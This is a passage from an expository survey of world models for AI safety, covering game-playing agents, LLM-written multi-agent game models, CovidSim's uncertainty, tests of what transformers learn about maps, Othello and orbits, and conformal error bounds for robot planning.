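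Checking a program against recorded play has the same limit as Aguilar Martín's sample test, since a program that reproduces the past can still be wrong about a situation that hasn't come up. But the recordings come from the agent's own attempts to win, not from random moves, so they are more likely to cover the situations that matter for its next plan. When a prediction fails, the agent can also see where the program is wrong while there is still time to revise it.

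The results also limit the scope of Aguilar Martín's conclusion. He and Rodionov both used GPT-5.4 models. With no written rules, Rodionov's checked version still completed 138 of the 183 levels with GPT-5.4 at xhigh effort, which it could hardly have done without inferring rules from its observations. Rodionov's agents could choose their own experiments and work on a problem for hours, while Aguilar Martín's models mostly revised code using an incomplete rulebook and a list of errors.

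### Public games and held-back games

GPT-5.6 Sol came close to the maximum score on the public games. The checked version completed all 183 levels at both effort settings, using fewer than half of the human baseline's 17,135 actions. With text notes, the agent left five levels unfinished at xhigh but completed all of them at max, with 41% fewer actions than the baseline. A strong enough agent therefore doesn't need to maintain a simulator to finish these games, though it still scored slightly higher with one. The checked version used about three times as much compute as text notes. Rodionov had also updated the surrounding software by then, so the improvement over GPT-5.5 is not due to the model alone.

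Each version played each game only once per setting, and a single bad run can outweigh the difference between two versions. With GPT-5.5 at xhigh, the checked version scored 4.8% on a game in which simplified code scored 100%. A perfect score there would have raised the checked version's average by 3.8 points, more than twice its lead over simplified code. The games were all public before GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out, so the models may have learned about them in training. Rodionov hid the names of the benchmark and the games from the agent, but a model could still recognise a game from its appearance.

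*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) also supports the view that how an agent explores matters as much as the code it writes. Courtis, Li and Sanner point out that systems like WorldCoder must be told in advance which objects a scene contains, whereas their agent works this out for itself. It keeps uncertain ideas in plain language, turns firmer ones into a program that it checks against past observations, and counts how each type of object has responded to each action. If the same action on the same type of object has had different effects, the program is probably missing a distinction, so the agent investigates. With Claude Opus 4.8, the agent scored 78.4% on the public games, compared with 1.5% for the model on its own. Without the counts, the agent's score fell by 20 points.

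The ARC Prize Foundation describes the public games as an easier demonstration set and withholds other games to test how well an agent generalises. Rodionov notes in the paper on his first agent that frontier systems scored below 1% on the benchmark in March 2026. He had no access to the withheld games, so his experiments do not show whether a checked program would also help on games the model has never seen. He proposes a verified test of the GPT-5.6 Sol agents to find out whether they are close to solving the whole benchmark or only its public part.

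## Formal models of situations involving people

Researchers can compare a generated program for a game with the game's official rules, but situations involving people have no such rulebook. Even deciding what a model of them should contain is hard. Position and speed were enough to predict where the cart in the warehouse would stop, but to predict whether a worker will step in front of it, a modeller might need to know how attentive and tired the worker is and how much they trust the brakes. Psychologists and economists have not agreed on a list of state variables as physicists have, and sensors can't measure most of the candidates directly.

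Many of the norms that guide people also go unstated. Warehouse workers may always let a loaded cart pass before an empty one, though no rule requires it. A written description of the warehouse would probably leave this norm out, and so would a model based on the description.

People also change their behaviour in response to the system that the model helps to control. If workers notice that the cart always brakes for them, they may step out more often. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point about self-driving cars: test results may no longer apply if human drivers become more aggressive around them. The transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) then depend on which system is in use, so data collected before it was introduced can give wrong estimates.

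### Why a safety model would have to include people

Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that a world model used for safety has to cover these social effects anyway. He has in mind a guard that surrounds a neural network, predicts the consequences of each action the network proposes, and blocks the harmful ones. Most discussions of world models concentrate on physics. A physical model might be enough to stop a robot from knocking something over, but a chatbot's reply does harm only through what its reader then believes or does.

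His main example is people's habit of attributing thoughts and feelings to anything that can hold a conversation. A guard for a chatbot would have to predict what a user will make of its replies, often with little evidence about that user. People are unreliable at this, so a model based on their intuitions would be unreliable too.

Worden then compares social theories with physical ones. Newton's mechanics has a known range of validity (speeds far below that of light) and explains a large amount of data with a few assumptions, and physicists can calculate the uncertainty of its predictions. He finds that social theories generally lack all three features, and expects that even a good one would imply that human behaviour is unpredictable. He doesn't test this sweeping comparison on any particular theory, but it explains why he calls a model of the social world a daunting research problem.

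### A set of behaviours in place of a prediction

Dalrymple and colleagues concede much of this, and note that a readable and highly accurate model of human behaviour would amount to an artificial general intelligence. They propose specifying a set of possible behaviours instead. Such a set can be readable and sound without predicting what anyone will do, but it may have to include a very wide range of behaviours.

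Suppose a worker stands 1 m from the cart's track, and the specification is that the cart never touches anyone while it is moving. The cart brakes as soon as the worker moves towards the track, and the brakes slow it by at least 1 m/s every second. A worker who can move at w m/s reaches the track in 1/w seconds. The cart is certain to lose only 1/w m/s in that time, so its speed must be no more than 1/w m/s when the worker starts to move.

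| What the model allows the worker to do | Highest speed that can be proved safe |
|---|---|
| Run in any direction at up to 5 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| Walk in any direction at up to 2 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| Move freely, but never onto the track while the cart is moving | No limit |

At 0.5 m/s, a cart that used to cover 100 m in ten seconds needs more than three minutes. Under the assumption in the last row, the cart needs no speed limit, but one careless worker makes that assumption false. The collision-avoidance proofs of Jeannin and colleagues rest on a similar assumption, that pilots obey each advisory within a set delay. Training makes this plausible for pilots, although one of the crews in the Überlingen collision followed the air traffic controller instead of the advisory. The warehouse could also put up a steel fence, and the model would then need an assumption about the fence instead of one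 about the workers.

A set of probability distributions is a compromise. If a worker steps onto the track in at most one of every 10,000 passes, the chance of a collision over 1,000 passes is at most 10%, whatever else the worker does. But someone has to measure that rate, and keep measuring it as the workers get used to the cart.

The difficulty is greater when the harm comes from words. A person's top speed limits how soon they can reach the track, but nothing similar limits what they might do after reading a message. If the set contains everything a reader could conceivably do, it includes harmful acts after almost any reply, so only a system that stays silent can be proved safe. Worden accepts that broad uncertainty about people may lead a guard to block more actions. His rule for building a guard is "If you don't understand it, don't let it happen", but he doesn't estimate how many useful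 actions such a guard would still permit.

### Language models as authors of formal games

Writing models by hand for every new situation would be impractical. Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, tested whether language models could write them from short descriptions. In one case, a robot is arranging seating for a corporate dinner in Riyadh. The host company has asked for men and women to sit together, but a member of the venue's staff privately tells the robot that the venue prefers to seat them separately.

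The required format was a partially observable stochastic game. It is a world model with several players, in which the next state depends on what all of them do. It gives a probability

P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ)

for each next state s′, where s is the present state and a₁ to aₙ are the players' actions. A separate function determines what each player observes. One way to describe the dinner in this format would be as follows.

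| Part of the game | At the dinner |
|---|---|
| Players | The robot, the host and the staff member |
| States | Which seating plan is in place, who knows about the disagreement, and whether anyone has settled it |
| Actions | The robot can follow either request or ask for a decision; the host can insist or give way |
| Probabilities | How likely the host is to insist when asked |
| Observations | The robot hears the private remark, but the host doesn't |

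Another modeller might reasonably add the guests or the venue's manager. Djaffal and colleagues' definition has no payoffs, because the model is meant only to predict what can happen and a separate planner chooses what to do.

The choice of states and actions matters for safety. Some proposed safeguards would have an AI system avoid actions that can't be undone, or preserve people's ability to influence what happens. These safeguards calculate reversibility and people's influence from the model, so they can't account for a person or an outcome that the model leaves out.

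The benchmark has 44 situations. Ten are toy cases with hand-written models, which the researchers used to test their scoring method. They left two others out of the main results to keep the samples balanced. For the remaining 32, five language models produced 410 outputs: 135 for simple games, 135 for open-ended situations such as sharing scarce resources, and 140 for situations that depend on cultural norms.

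A mechanical check tested whether each output ran and was consistent, for example whether its probabilities added up to one. Of the 135 models of games, 134 passed. A second check compared the structure of those 134 with a reference model written by the researchers, and only 28 matched it exactly.

### How the structural score works

The scoring program first pairs up the players, states and actions of the two models, so that a different name or order doesn't count as an error. It then follows both models for up to three moves from the start, and compares which states can follow each action, how likely they are and where the game ends. Coverage, C, is the share of the reference that the generated model reproduces. Precision, P, is the share of the generated model that also appears in the reference. The score combines them as

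F1 = 2CP / (C + P).

As a simplified example, suppose the reference has ten elements and the generated model has 40, of which eight match. Then C is 0.8, P is 0.2 and F1 is 0.32. The generated model includes most of the reference elements, but its F1 is low because its other 32 elements don't match any of them.

The average score was 0.366, raised considerably by the 28 exact matches. The other 106 models averaged only about 0.2. The table gives each language model's average over its 27 attempts.

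| Language model | Coverage | Precision | F1 | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 9 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 1 |

Coverage was higher than precision for all five, so they added structure more often than they omitted it. In one bidding game, the reference has two bid levels and the instructions rule out inventing others. Claude Opus 5 nevertheless wrote a model with four bid levels and 101 states, which scored 0.04. A planner using it would choose between strategies that don't exist in the game. This model also passed the researchers' automatic checklist for meaning, as did all 135 models of games.

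### Why a low score can be misleading

Two modellers can describe the same events at different levels of detail. One might go straight from "the robot asks the host" to "the host decides", while another adds a state in which the host is thinking it over. The extra state lowers the score even if both models are reasonable. It can also push the ending past the third move, where the comparison stops. Differences that appear only after that point don't affect the score.

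The hand-written models of the toy cases should have scored close to 1, but three of the ten scored only 0.68 to 0.78. Djaffal and colleagues attribute this to differences in how finely the models branch. The score also depends heavily on the method of comparison. With a simpler method that compares collections of features, the same 135 models of games averaged about 0.72, and Qwen ranked first, although Claude was still last.

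Llama 3.3, by far the oldest of the five language models, had the most exact matches. This suggests that the score partly measures whether a formalisation is as compact as the reference. Scores varied more between games (from 0.10 to 0.63) than between language models. Djaffal and colleagues infer that some descriptions allow several reasonable formalisations, though the references for those games may be unusual. The invented bids are clearer evidence of error because they contradict the instructions.

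The mechanical check was harder to pass in the open-ended situations, where 104 of 135 outputs passed. Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol passed every time but produced very different kinds of model. In a comparison of one model per situation, all 11 of Claude's models gave at least one player a choice between actions, but only one of GPT-5.6 Sol's did. A planner is of no use on a model in which no player has a choice. The language models other than Claude now mostly left out expected structure instead of adding to it.

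### What naming the country changed

Djaffal and colleagues argue that a faithful model of the Riyadh dinner should leave the conflict open and not infer a rule from the country's name. When Saudi Arabia was named, GPT's model had two possible endings, while Qwen's had five, including some in which the host and the venue still disagree.

This difference would affect safety calculations that use empowerment, a measure of a person's influence. In the simplest case, empowerment equals log₂ n, where n is the number of outcomes the person can bring about. If the host could bring about every ending, the host's empowerment at the same dinner would be 2.3 bits in Qwen's model and 1 bit in GPT's. Djaffal and colleagues did not calculate such measures or test a planner on the models.

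Without the country's name, GPT's model had different endings and gave the robot fewer actions. These details are doubtful, because the listed endings include a review by human resources, which fits another case in the benchmark better than a dinner. In that case, a robot in a personnel department receives an anonymous complaint about a manager, without evidence. With the label "Crowded India", Llama wrote a model of eight states in which the robot could act against the manager within two steps. With "USA (Native American)", its model had a chain of 16 states. These labels change more than the country, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the country's name.

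Naming the country lowered the average structural score over the 14 cultural situations by 0.144 for Qwen, 0.061 for GPT and 0.021 for Claude, and raised it by 0.010 for Llama. The figure for DeepSeek is an estimate based on the other four. The checklist score for meaning changed by at most 0.019, so a checklist alone would not have shown the effect on structure.

Some of these changes may be due to chance. Each language model wrote only one version per situation and condition, and identical requests can produce different models. In the games, only four of the 45 pairings of a language model and a game gave an exact match all three times. It is also unclear which changes are unjustified, since a country's name can be relevant information. The researchers planned to have at least two people judge the differences without seeing the location labels but had not yet done so, and they therefore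 did not call the changes bias.

### CovidSim: a hand-built model of a population

Experts can also write a model of people by hand and refine it over many years. CovidSim, an epidemic simulator from Imperial College London, builds partly on code from 2005 and 2006. It simulates individuals who meet in households, schools, universities and workplaces, and lets users add measures such as closing schools or isolating the sick. In March 2020 the Imperial team used it for Report 9, which advised how to contain COVID-19. According to the University of Cambridge, the model's results suggested that up to half a million people in the UK could die if the country took no measures, and many people have cited this as a main reason for the lockdown that soon followed. Because the country did take measures, nobody could compare that forecast with what happened.

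The team did not publish the code immediately. When it became available, software engineers called it "horrible" and "a buggy mess", according to Nature's *Critiqued coronavirus simulation gets thumbs up from code-checking efforts* (2020). But poor code does not necessarily give wrong results. A reviewer for Codecheck, a service that reruns the code behind research papers, reproduced the main findings of Report 9, and the service issued a certificate for them in May (CODECHECK, 2020). Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results* says most of the new figures differed from the published ones by less than 5%. They differed partly because the reviewer averaged ten runs, while Report 9 used a single run.

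A successful rerun shows that the code produces the published numbers, but not whether the assumptions about people are right. CovidSim has 940 input parameters, and in early 2020 nobody knew the correct values of many important ones. In a later test, researchers selected 19 influential parameters, gave each a plausible range and ran the public version 3,000 times for each of two scenarios.

In the scenario with stricter control, Report 9 had predicted 8,700 deaths over 800 days. The new runs averaged nearly twice as many, and some unlikely combinations of input values gave five or six times as many. The researchers measured relative uncertainty as the standard deviation divided by the mean (σ/μ). In this scenario, it was about three times as large for the predicted deaths as for the inputs, so inputs that typically varied by 20% gave predictions that varied by about 60%. In the other scenario,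 it was twice as large for the predictions as for the inputs.

Three parameters accounted for about half of the variation in predicted deaths in the stricter scenario and two thirds in the other. One was a property of the disease, the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious. The other two were how much social distancing reduced contact and how long people with symptoms took to isolate. Anyone could find the last two values in the input files, but their true values depended on how the public would respond to rules it had never lived under.

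Even these wider ranges did not contain the recorded deaths well. In both scenarios, the simulated epidemic took off too late, probably because the real one had started earlier than Report 9 assumed. The Imperial team's main message was that the country would need several measures at once, and the team had not claimed that its settings would match the death counts of the following months. But varying 19 parameters did not make CovidSim a sound overapproximation, because the ranges did not allow for a wrong starting date or for anything missing from the model's structure.

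## Taxi routes and planetary orbits: accurate prediction without the right model

Anyone can open CovidSim's input files and read its assumptions about people. A neural network has no such files, so researchers have to use its outputs or the numbers it computes internally to infer what it has learned. Accurate predictions are weak evidence of what it has learned, because different models of the world can make the same predictions in familiar cases and different ones when the task changes.

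### Two tests on a street with four junctions

Suppose a two-way street runs west to east through junctions A, B, C and D. Every trip starts at A, and a network learns from recorded trips to predict the next move, east or west. The usual test counts how often its top prediction is legal. A network could get a perfect score without keeping track of where the car is, by predicting "east" first and then a U-turn after every move, since a driver on this street can always go back.

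In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues propose two stricter tests. Both compare histories (the moves so far) by the continuations the network allows after them. A continuation can be many moves long, and a move counts as allowed if the network gives it a probability above 1%.

The compression test takes two histories that reach the same state and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. "East" and "east, east, west" both end at B. The U-turn network goes west after the first and east after the second, so it fails the test.

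The distinction test takes two histories that reach different states. "East" ends at B and "east, east" ends at C. A driver can go either way from both junctions, so distinguishing them takes two moves. "East, east" is possible from B but would run off the end of the street from C. The U-turn network allows the same continuations after both histories, so it fails this test too.

Vafa and colleagues prove that a network has fully recovered the rules of a game if, after every sequence of moves, it allows every legal next move and no illegal one. But a network that is nearly perfect at this may have recovered almost nothing. Their example is a Connect Four board with seven columns and 1,000 rows, on which play continues until the board is full. A column chosen at random is a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although choosing it requires no information about the board.

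### The street map of Manhattan

The researchers applied these tests to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and generated directions between them on a map of 4,580 junctions. One network learned from shortest routes, a second from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and a third from random drives. When given a start and destination it had not seen together in training, each network produced a complete valid route 96 to 99% of the time. The network trained on shortest routes without traffic produced the shortest possible route in 97% of cases.

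| Test (scores in per cent) | Shortest routes | Shortest routes with traffic | Random drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top prediction is a legal turn | About 100 | About 100 | About 100 |
| Current junction can be read from the network's internal numbers | 91 | 92 | 99 |
| Compression: same state, same continuations | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Distinction: share of the real differences that the network reproduces | 20 | 24 | 100 |
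| Distinction: share of the network's differences that are real | 35 | 37 | 99 |

The researchers generated routes with each network and drew the street map that these routes implied. They added a false street only when real streets could not account for a route. Even the map from the network trained on random drives had streets that pointed in impossible directions and passed over other streets. As a control, the researchers drew a map from correct routes with random mistakes added at the same rate as the network's errors. This map looked much more like Manhattan, so the network's errors were not just random mistakes.

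The faulty maps led to failures on detours. The researchers simulated detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with another legal one from which the destination could still be reached. Replacing 1% of turns reduced the shortest-route network's share of valid routes from 99% to 69%, and replacing 10% reduced it to 8%.

The network trained on random drives coped far better, still producing valid routes 97% of the time when half of its turns were replaced. This is probably because random drives take a car to places that efficient routes avoid, so the network could recover from a detour. Its compression score of 50% makes it look worse than it is, because a pair of histories fails the test if even one of 30 sampled continuations contains a turn that the network allows after one history but not after the other. Rare errors therefore have a large effect on the score.

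The researchers also tested language models on puzzles about how three people are seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues determined the arrangement. But when two sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it treated the two sets alike in only 21% of cases.

### Planetary orbits and the wrong law of gravity

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which allowed him to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force

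F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also applies to problems that Kepler's ellipses don't cover. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts orbits has learned anything like it.

They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict where the planets would be next. On new solar systems, the transformer's mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a forecast in which nothing moves. A hundred steps ahead, it was still roughly 1,000 times smaller.

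The researchers then tested the network's inductive bias, the kind of rule it tends to learn when a few examples fit several rules. On the four-junction street, they could give each junction a random label of 0 or 1, train the network on a few labelled trips, and have it label others. If it learns in terms of position, two trips that end at B always get the same label. A trip that ends at B and one that ends at C should get different labels in about half of the random labellings.

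For the orbits, the researchers made 100 datasets of 100 examples each. Every label was a simple function of the masses, relative positions and velocities, which make up the state in Newton's theory. They trained a separate copy of the network on each dataset, then compared the copies' answers for new orbits with those of a learner that was given the true state. The copies often gave similar answers for very different states, and different answers for very similar ones.

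A more direct test used the force itself. The researchers gave the network 1% of the true forces on the planets of our own solar system, and its predictions of the rest were poor. They next trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. To find the law behind its predictions, they used symbolic regression, a search through combinations of basic operations for a short formula that fits the data. Five samples of the predictions gave five different formulas, including

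F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)),

which doesn't depend on distance at all. When a simple method with access to the true state made the predictions, the same search found Newton's law in all five samples.

The odd formulas suggest that the network's predictions follow no simple law. They are probably not what the network computes, because symbolic regression returns the best short formula it can find even if none fits well.

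The same study includes a test of three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet, with the force given at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the others. Most of the results were poor. The task was solvable in principle, because the masses don't change within one solar system and the force depends only on distance. But the prompt did not label the numbers as forces, and the test covered only five solar systems. It also provides little evidence about newer models.

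### Kepler's model or Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the orbit network failed because of how it was built. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated the bins as unrelated symbols. It had to learn from data that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501, and it learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues tried to read the coordinates from the network's representation of the bins, they obtained an R² of 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect match. Newton's law depends on distance, which a network can't calculate accurately without accurate positions.

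They therefore entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small prediction errors now built up until the simulated planet fell into the sun or flew away, so they added random noise to the training inputs to make the network more robust. They also simplified the data to a single planet orbiting a sun of fixed mass.

What the new networks learned depended on how many past positions they received. For a short time step Δt, Newton's mechanics needs only two:

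next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

When a network received only the last two positions, the researchers could read the gravitational force from its internal numbers almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999. When a second network received 100 positions, the R² for the force fell to about 0.9, but they could read the dimensions of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998. The second network had apparently learned Kepler's model. It also predicted better, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two points.

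This reply weakens the claim that transformers can't learn physical laws from orbits, but it supports the broader point that a network can predict accurately without the right model. Choosing the network that predicted best would have selected Kepler's model over Newton's, which is more general. Fitting an ellipse works well until something disturbs the orbit, such as a second massive planet. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network would handle such unfamiliar cases better, much as weather models with equations handled some unprecedented extremes better. They also had to know Newton's law before they could look for the force.

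### The board inside an Othello network

The best-known evidence that predictors do learn world models comes from Othello, a game in which players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and turn over their opponent's. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They then trained probes, small separate classifiers that use the network's internal numbers to predict whether each square is black, white or empty. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), the best probes had error rates of 1.7 to 4.6% in the network's deeper layers.

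Those probes were small neural networks, so they might have computed part of the board state themselves. Simpler linear probes, which only take weighted sums, were wrong more than 20% of the time. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that this was because Othello-GPT represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, not as black or white. Linear probes trained with player and opponent labels worked well.

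Both teams also edited the network's internal board and found that its predicted moves changed to match. This is stronger evidence than a probe alone, because it indicates that the network uses the board to choose its moves. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tested seven types of language model, including Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5, and also concluded that such models learn the board.

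But the result depends on the training games. Vafa and colleagues' 2024 study tested two Othello networks that Li's team had trained. Both did well on legal moves and on probes. The one trained on artificial games scored 98% on the compression test, while the one trained on championship games scored 0%. When the researchers replaced 10% of the moves with other legal ones, the network trained on artificial games still completed 97% of its games without an illegal move, compared with 5% for the one trained on championship games. As in Manhattan, the network trained on varied, aimless play learned more of the rules than the one trained on skilled play.

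In the 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues also trained Othello networks to draw the board. The networks often drew boards that had some discs wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the real board. Junctions B and C on the four-junction street also have the same legal moves, and networks trained on a similar five-position street tended to confuse such positions. A network can fail to distinguish them and still predict the next move well.

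The evidence from that study is mixed, however. The researchers also trained transformers to identify which player had more discs. A transformer that had first learned to predict Othello moves was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one trained from scratch. Learning to predict moves had evidently given the first transformer useful information about the board, even if it did not treat every board as a distinct state.

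### A theorem about capable agents

In *General agents contain world models*, Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind prove more generally that an agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must have learned an approximation of its environment's transition function. Anyone who can observe its choices can recover that approximation without looking inside the agent.

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent observes the full state and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

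The recovery method offers the agent a choice between two incompatible outcomes. Suppose a robot pushes a heavy door that doesn't always open. Its goal is to push 100 times and have the door open either at most k times or more than k times, and its first action commits it to one of these. A competent robot picks the more likely outcome. If its choice switches when k is around 70, the door opens about 70% of the time.

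If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ the recovered one, the theorem guarantees that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an agent with a failure rate of 10% on goals with up to 101 subgoals, a transition probability of 0.5 can be estimated to within about 0.07. Getting within 0.01 would require about 5,600 subgoals. The error is larger relative to the probability when events are rare. If an accident happens once in 1,000 attempts, the error can be almost 0.005, nearly five times the probability itself. The recovered model may therefore leave the accident out entirely, which is a serious weakness if the model is meant for safety checks.

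Small errors also add up over a long plan. A proof in *World Models in Pieces* (2026) uses the bound that an error of Δ in a model's transition probabilities changes the chance of achieving a goal by at most nΔ, where n is the goal's depth. With an error of 0.07, the bound exceeds 1 after 15 subgoals, so it no longer limits the change. The actual change may be much smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

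The theorem is consistent with the taxi results because it applies only to agents that are competent over a wide range of goals. The shortest-route network was good at one kind of task and failed when detours changed that task. Richens and colleagues also prove that one can recover nothing about the transition probabilities from the choices of an agent that is only good at achieving immediate outcomes.

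They tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the average error of the recovered model still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that sometimes choose at random and to environments they can only partly observe. There are exceptions. If every state looks the same to the agent, for example, its best choices don't depend on the transition probabilities, so the probabilities can't be recovered from those choices.

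Even when recovery works, it produces a table of probabilities, and the method does not condense that table into a law that a person could read. For 20 states and five actions, the table has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 entries, and the number grows with the square of the number of states. Someone also has to define the states beforehand.

### From a network to a program

Explicit formulas or code would be easier to check. Symbolic regression can find a formula if the network's predictions follow a simple one. As Vafa and colleagues note, Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravity this way in 2023, from a network that had Newton's laws of motion built in. The method is less suitable for procedures that take several steps and use memory.

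In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) developed MIPS, an automatic method for such procedures. They first trained the smallest recurrent network they could find that performed a task perfectly. A recurrent network reads a list one item at a time and carries a hidden state, a short list of numbers, from each step to the next. MIPS simplifies the network, checks whether its hidden states fall into separate clusters that can represent bits or whole numbers, and searches for formulas that link one cluster to the next. It then writes the formulas as a Python program.

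For the addition of two binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, which represent two bits: the current digit of the sum and the carry. If a and b are the next digits and c is the carry, the program computes

digit = a XOR b XOR c, and new carry = 1 if a + b + c > 1, otherwise 0.

The usual way to add binary numbers by hand uses XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. The researchers then used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, to prove that the program correctly adds any two binary numbers, including ones outside the test data. The proof took manual work. It covers the program, so it applies to the network only if the conversion was exact.

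MIPS produced correct programs for 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo failed to solve from examples. GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 in total. The tasks were simple, such as adding up the last five numbers in a list, and none needed a hidden state of more than 81 numbers. The method failed when noise blurred the clusters or when the network stored information as continuous quantities, as it did to find the most frequent number in a list.

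A converted program can also be explicit in form but hard to read and audit. Without the simplification step, MIPS turned the network for adding the last five numbers into code with starting values such as 198, −11 and 483. With it, the code stored the five numbers and added them, so it would be easy to audit.

Othello-GPT has 25 million weights and the orbit network has 109 million, and nobody has converted either into a complete program. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* addresses the smaller task of finding individual units that follow readable rules. In February 2026, Liu and colleagues still described extracting simple laws from large general-purpose networks as an open challenge. Their own orbit networks contained the force in a readable form, but the team did not extract an equation from them. Other researchers leave the network unchanged and try to bound its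 errors from the outside.

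## Robots that plan from camera images: putting error bounds on a learned model

Two robot arms have to carry a rope over an obstacle, each holding one end. An engineer can describe the arms by their joint angles, but the rope can sag, twist and fold in too many ways for a short list of variables to describe its shape. A cluttered table is also hard to describe this way, because the list would change whenever someone added a cup. Even with a suitable list, the robot would have to estimate the variables from camera images, and training a network to do that can take many images labelled with the correct values.

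A learned world model avoids this work by finding its own variables in recorded images and actions. But nobody knows what those variables mean, so nobody can tell where the model will fail by reading it. In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) therefore measured how wrong such a model tends to be and built a planner that accepts a plan only if it stays safe despite errors of that size.

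### From a camera image to 24 numbers

The model of the rope has two parts. An encoder network compresses each camera image from 150,528 numbers (three colour values for each of 224 × 224 pixels) to 12. A single image doesn't show how fast the rope is moving, so the latent state contains these 12 numbers and the change in each since the previous image. A predictor network takes these 24 numbers and an action, and predicts the next 24.

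Both networks learned from 15,000 simulated episodes of about 80 steps each, in which the arms moved the rope along random paths. If s is the latent state computed from the recorded images and ŝ is the predicted one, the main training loss is

L = (‖ŝ₁ − s₁‖² + ‖ŝ₂ − s₂‖² + … + ‖ŝ₅ − s₅‖²) / 5,

the average squared distance between the two over five steps. Each prediction becomes the input to the next, so the training also penalises errors that build up. This matters a great deal for planning. In a simpler task with a two-jointed arm, the planner reached its goal in 83.5% of trials with a model trained this way, but in only 24.5% with one trained on single steps.

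An encoder could reduce this loss to zero by giving every image the same 12 numbers, but the model would then be useless. A second term in the loss prevents this by pushing the latent states to spread out in a roughly bell-shaped distribution. This kind of model, called a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), doesn't have to generate the next image, so it can leave out details such as the grain of the tabletop. However, nothing in the loss indicates which details matter for safety.

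The robot needs a picture of the goal to plan, such as the rope stretched out at the far end of the table. The encoder turns the picture into a latent state, and the planner searches for actions whose predicted results come close to that state. The robot carries out the first action, takes a new image and plans again. *RoboJEPA* (2026) searches by scoring many candidate sequences of actions, while Nath and colleagues calculate how a small change in each action would alter the predicted result. Their planner brought the simulated rope to its goal in 94% of trials, compared with 25% for the best of three earlier latent models, which used their usual planner.

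Much larger models now exist. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that V-JEPA 2 learned from over a million hours of internet video, and that a version trained further on a little robot data takes about 16 seconds to plan each action, compared with about four minutes for planning with generated video. Google DeepMind's Genie 4 generates interactive scenes that stay consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3, though details can still drift, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio*.

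### Drawing a region around a prediction

Nath and colleagues use conformal prediction, a statistical method that needs only a sample of the model's errors. Bak and Tran ran the aircraft networks on every possible rounded input, but a model that takes camera images has too many possible inputs for that.

Suppose a model predicts one number, the height of the rope, and a researcher compares 99 predictions with what happened. She sorts the 99 errors from smallest to largest. If the next error is exchangeable with these, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so there is at least a 90% chance that it is no larger than the 90th error. This holds for any network and any distribution of errors.

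The rope model's errors have 24 components, so the researchers first reduce each error to a single score,

r = eᵀ Σ⁻¹ e,

where e is the actual latent state minus the predicted one and Σ describes how much the errors usually vary in each direction. If the typical error is 0.1 in one component and 0.01 in another, and the two are unrelated, an error of 0.1 scores 1 in the first component but 100 in the second. All errors that score no more than a cut-off q form an ellipsoid, which is the region that contains the next error with the chosen probability.

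A plan of T steps offers T chances of leaving the region. To keep the total failure probability at or below δ, the method allows each step a probability of δ/T. The sum is then at most δ, even if an error at one step makes an error at the next more likely. With n calibration samples, the cut-off is the score at position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ/T)⌉

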